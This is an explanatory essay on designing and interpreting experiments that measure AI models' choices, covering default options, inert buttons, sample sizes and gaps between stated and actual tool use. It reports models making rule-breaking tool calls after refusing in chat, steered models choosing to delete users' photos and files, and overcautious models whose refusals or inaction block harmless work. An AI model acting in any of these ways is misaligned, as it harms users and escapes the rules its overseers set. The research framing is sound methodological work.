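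Dropping replies that choose neither option can hide much of the uncertainty in a result. Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier study of self-driving car dilemmas using 50,000 scenarios and an old model, Llama 2. The model clearly picked one of the two cases in about 80% of its replies, and 53% of those picks were for Case 1. Case 1's share would be 42% if all the unclear replies counted for Case 2, and 63% if they all counted for Case 1.

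### Reversing the default

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two outcomes a model would choose for a runaway train. In outcome X, the train kills one worker for certain. In outcome Y, it heads towards two workers, who each have a 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so the answer isn't obvious.

The test needs at least three versions, each in a fresh session. "Pressing" here means making a tool call.

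| Version | Tools | Result of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| X needs a press | One, which brings about X | Y happens |
| X is the default | One, which brings about Y | X happens |
| Two buttons | One for each outcome | The train waits and the system asks again |

Suppose that the model brings about X in 40% of trials when X needs a press and in 70% when X is the default. The researcher can separate the model's leaning from the effect of the default:

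balanced preference for X = (40% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 55%

default shift = (70% − 40%) ÷ 2 = 15 points

On average, the model chooses X slightly more often than Y, and making either option the default raises its share by 15 points. A researcher who ran only the version in which X needs a press would report a preference for Y, by 60% to 40%, while one who ran only the version in which X is the default would report a preference for X, by 70% to 30%.

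The two-button version can show whether anything besides the default changed. In the simple model used earlier for organ donation, 30% of trials follow any default and 40% choose X regardless, so without a default X's share should be 40% divided by the remaining 70%, or 57%. The balanced preference is a little lower, at 55%, because the trials that follow any default split evenly between X and Y. If the two-button version gave 75%, something besides the default must have changed, perhaps the names of the tools.

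Names and order should vary too. The prompt should describe X first in half the trials, and the single worker should be on the north track as often as on the south track. Letters and numbers make poor names because models can favour particular ones. A button experiment described below used pairs such as "violet" and "yellow", or "guitar" and "piano".

The test should include equal-harm trials, with one worker on each track and their positions assigned at random. Since one worker dies either way, the number of deaths could not cause a default shift in these trials. If one worker died more often than the other, that would reveal a bias from the names or their order. A few trials should also have an empty track. A model that lets the train hit a worker when the other track is empty may not have understood the question, or may rarely press the button.

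To measure habit, the researcher can run the press-or-wait versions again with both tracks empty. The model in the example pressed in 40% of trials in one version and 30% in the other, or 35% on average. If it also presses in 35% of trials when nobody is in danger, its reluctance to press is not specific to killing. If it presses in 90% of those trials, the workers' presence must be making it hold back.

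A strong habit of inaction can make a model look cautious. Command R 7B, one of five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, made few unsafe tool calls partly because it rarely called tools at all. It called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

Reversing the default gives correct results even when a model has an extreme habit. A model that pressed the button in 10% of trials, regardless of the outcomes, would bring about X in 10% of trials when X needed a press and in 90% when X was the default. Its balanced preference would be 50%, and its default shift would be 40 points.

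### Buttons that do nothing

Some experiments give the model a button that does nothing, rather than the option to press no button. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear and other unpleasant states. They then added this pattern to a model's activity while it was working, a technique called *steering*, and made the model choose between two buttons. In one pair, the first button permanently deleted the user's poems and the photos of their children, while the other flipped "a switch connected to nothing".

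The model had to name the inert button to choose it, and the researchers excluded replies that named neither button. This makes it a two-button format, although a chart in the paper labels the choice as deleting the photos "instead of doing nothing". The inert button resembles "Maintain Route" in the train story. The results only show what a steered model does when it has to press something, so we can't tell from them whether it would press either button if it could wait.

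*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) mainly tested whether models report the pain pattern when it is active, and found that they almost never do. It also repeated the button task. The prompt told the model that it "must press one of them now" and answer with one word. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos when the alternative was the inert switch and when it was a button that turned on a desk lamp.

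| Alternative | No steering | Pain | Sadness | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert switch | 0% | 56% | 56% | 19% |
| Desk lamp | 0% | 80% | 29% | 23% |

Sadness had the same effect as pain when the alternative was an inert switch, but pain had a much larger effect when the alternative was turning on a lamp. Turning on a lamp is nearly as harmless as doing nothing, yet changing the alternative reverses the conclusion about whether the effect is specific to pain. An inert switch is therefore not a neutral substitute for waiting. It is unclear why the two alternatives produce such different results, but a switch connected to nothing is an odd option, and a model may have less reason to choose it.

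The order of the buttons mattered even more when the choice was between the inert switch and a button that would relieve the model's pain but delete all the user's files. Under the pain pattern, the same model deleted the files in 67% of trials when the prompt described that button first and in 9% when it came second. Averaging the two orders gives 38%, which hides this 58-point difference.

Tagliabue and colleagues used a good check on what such choices mean. They asked the model which button would be "better" to press and, separately, which would be "worse". Without steering, the model always gave opposite answers. When steered with the pain pattern, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, but it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The researchers therefore don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. The same check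 would work for the train if researchers asked in separate sessions which outcome is better and which is worse.

Inaction was already a problem in pilot tests, where the largest model (72 billion parameters) pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. The researchers then fine-tuned all their models on 1,684 examples meant to stop them denying that they have feelings. This produced usable answers, but they came from altered models. Ferrara later moved the question into the user's message and got choices from the 32-billion-parameter model without that training, so changing the format may sometimes be enough.

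A version that lets the model wait would offer only the harmful button and state that nothing will happen if the model doesn't press it. If the model deleted the photos in 56% of trials when the alternative was an inert button, but in 10% when it could wait, most of the deletions would depend on the model having to press something.

### How many trials

A researcher who wants to tell a 50% rate from a 60% rate needs about 390 independent samples in each version. The usual calculation allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, which gives the number 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which gives 0.84:

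samples per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388 samples. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about four times as many. The researcher can spread the 390 samples evenly over the different names and orders, as long as the aim is only to compare the versions as a whole.

The gap between 40% and 70% in the train example is much larger, and about 40 samples per version would usually be enough to detect it. But the 95% confidence interval for the balanced preference would then be about 45% to 65%, so the researcher would know that the default mattered but not which outcome the model favoured. With 390 samples per version, the interval would be about 52% to 58%.

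These figures assume that the samples are independent, and repeated replies to one prompt are not. If the researcher collects m replies to each wording, and r measures how alike those replies are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then

effective samples = total replies ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Ten wordings with 39 replies each make 390 replies. If r, the correlation between replies to the same wording, is 0.3, they give about as much information as 31 independent replies. Collecting a million replies to each wording would raise that only to 33, whereas 390 different wordings with one reply each would give as much information as 390 independent replies. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether the answer depends on incidental details of the wording.

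Models can be very consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, ran each scenario five times on each of ten models. The models made the same decision all five times in about 80% of scenarios. They were just as consistent when human annotators had split two to one over the right decision as when the annotators had agreed, so a consistent answer doesn't show that the question was easy. Repeating questions is still somewhat useful, because models with more consistent answers also tended to change their decisions less when the researchers asked for them in another format.

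A sample can look larger than it is when many of its choices are repeats. In their main button experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues collected 808 first choices for each pair of buttons and calculated that this gave them about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift. But those choices came from 101 scenarios and from two groups of trials that used the same random seeds and did not differ until the first press of the relief button. If the seeds worked as intended, the second group mostly repeated the first. Ferrara handled the repetition better by treating all the replies to one scenario as a single block when calculating confidence intervals.

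### What models say and what they do with tools

People don't always act as they say they would, as the experiments with mice and meals showed, and the same may be true of models. Several studies have compared a model's general values with its choices in particular situations. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only limited agreement between values and choices, both in ten models and in 47 people. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found poor agreement in six models. But these studies counted choices in written scenarios as actions, so they compared one kind of statement with another.

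Asking a model directly about its own conduct has the same limitation. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents situations in which an observer can report someone or stay silent. It asks whether reporting is right, whether people report, and "Do you report?" The last question comes closest to a decision, but the model still has to give an answer to stay silent, and answering that it would report doesn't send a report to anyone.

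Gupta and colleagues came closer to comparing words with actions. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and versions with tools. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by trying to retrieve protected data or skipping a required approval. The table gives the share of requests each model refused in chat and how often it made an unsafe call for a request it had refused. The last column shows how the second figure varied across three *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before the request.

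| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Range across system prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39–63% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23–49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11–37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3–25% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4–18% |

So a model that refused in chat could still act when it had tools. These models are fairly small or old, but Cartagena and Teixeira found conflicts between text and tool calls in more capable ones.

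The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, because the requests changed too. The chat versions don't mention tools, while the others name a particular tool. A model might refuse a vague request for private records but fill in a form when the user names the form. To separate the effect of tools from the effect of wording, a researcher could use the same request in three conditions: the model has no tools, it has a description of the tools and must state what it would do, or it can use them.

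*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tried something similar with agents that choose which software package to install. It first asked for the choice in prose and then required a tool call. The paper warns that what an agent says it would choose "is not what it does". In another version, the agent had to give a package and a reason in the same tool call, and the reason never named a different package. An explanation given with an action may therefore be a better guide to that action than a prediction made beforehand, although it could also be a justification of a choice already made.

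Making a model safer can also just mean making it less active. Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in each model. When they strengthened it enough to remove nearly all unsafe tool calls, the models also stopped using tools for harmless requests or produced garbled text. A test that counted only unsafe calls would have missed these failures.

### When to remove inaction

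A forced choice is the right test for finding out which of two outcomes a model favours, because a default option can obscure that preference, as can refusals that come from a general policy against answering moral questions. A forced choice also suits a system that must always produce one of two results, such as hospital software that assigns every patient to either the urgent or the ordinary queue.

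A test with only two buttons misrepresents an agent that can stop or ask for help. Suppose a model with two buttons chooses X in 80% of trials, but when it also has a tool that alerts a human operator, it uses that tool in 90% of trials. The 80% is a fair measure of how strongly it leans toward X over the other outcome, but a poor forecast of what it will do when it can alert the operator. *DelegationBench* avoids this mistake by counting acting and asking as separate decisions.

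A test that allows inaction can also mislead. Refusing a request in a chat window usually leaves the world as it was, but refusing to act at the junction lets the train run on. A model that developers trained to refuse when in doubt could therefore do harm there, even if refusing made it safe in chat. The test should match the system people will actually use, including what happens if the model does nothing, any time limit, and whether someone is there to answer its questions.

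Another approach is to make refusal an action. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives the agent a tool for refusing unsafe tasks, so a refusal appears in the log like any other tool call and nobody can mistake it for a blank reply. But the agent may take the tool as a hint that some of the tasks are unsafe and that it is expected to refuse them. Comparing results with and without the tool would show how much difference it makes.

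### Reporting a range

One could object that this design cannot find a model's real preference because no wording is neutral. The two-button version has to name both buttons and list one of them first. Stating what happens after a refusal may discourage refusals. The number of options can also matter. When Montero-Porras and colleagues limited models to choosing 0, 15 or 30 instead of any whole number up to 30, pre-filled answers had less influence in both of their games.

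The objection is correct, but a researcher can still report how much the answer varies and which conclusions survive. Gupta and colleagues found that Qwen3 made unsafe calls after 39% to 63% of its chat refusals, depending on the system prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B after 11% to 37%. Qwen3 did worse than Llama under every combination of prompts. The ranges for Mistral and Gemma overlap, so their ranking could depend on the prompt. In the train example, X's share runs from 40% to 70%, which supports the claim that the default matters but not that the model reliably chooses X.

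A range also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Adding strange wordings can widen it, and dropping awkward ones after seeing the results can narrow it, so the researcher should choose the set before running the test. For a system already in use, the middle of the range may not matter. If X will be the default at the real junction, the best forecast is 70%, because the balanced preference of 55% describes a situation that won't arise.

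Readers can check such a claim only if the researcher publishes:

- the full prompts, including the tool descriptions and the stated result of not responding;
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and the software that handled its tool calls;
- the number of different wordings, and of replies to each;
- the results for every version and order, as well as the averages;
- a separate count of each kind of inaction.

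The separate counts can change the interpretation of the whole test. Suppose the train example had 390 trials in each press-or-wait version, with these results:

| | X needs a press | X is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the button | 156 | 117 |
| Stated that it would wait | 150 | 190 |
| Refused | 44 | 43 |
| Asked a question | 30 | 30 |
| Empty reply or timeout | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all trials ending in X | 40% | 70% |

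In the trials where the model either pressed or said it would wait, it chose X 51% of the time when X required a press and 62% when X was the default. The balanced preference hardly changes, at 56%, but the default shift falls from 15 points to between 5 and 6. Most of the original shift came from refusals, questions and missing replies, which had all been counted as waiting.
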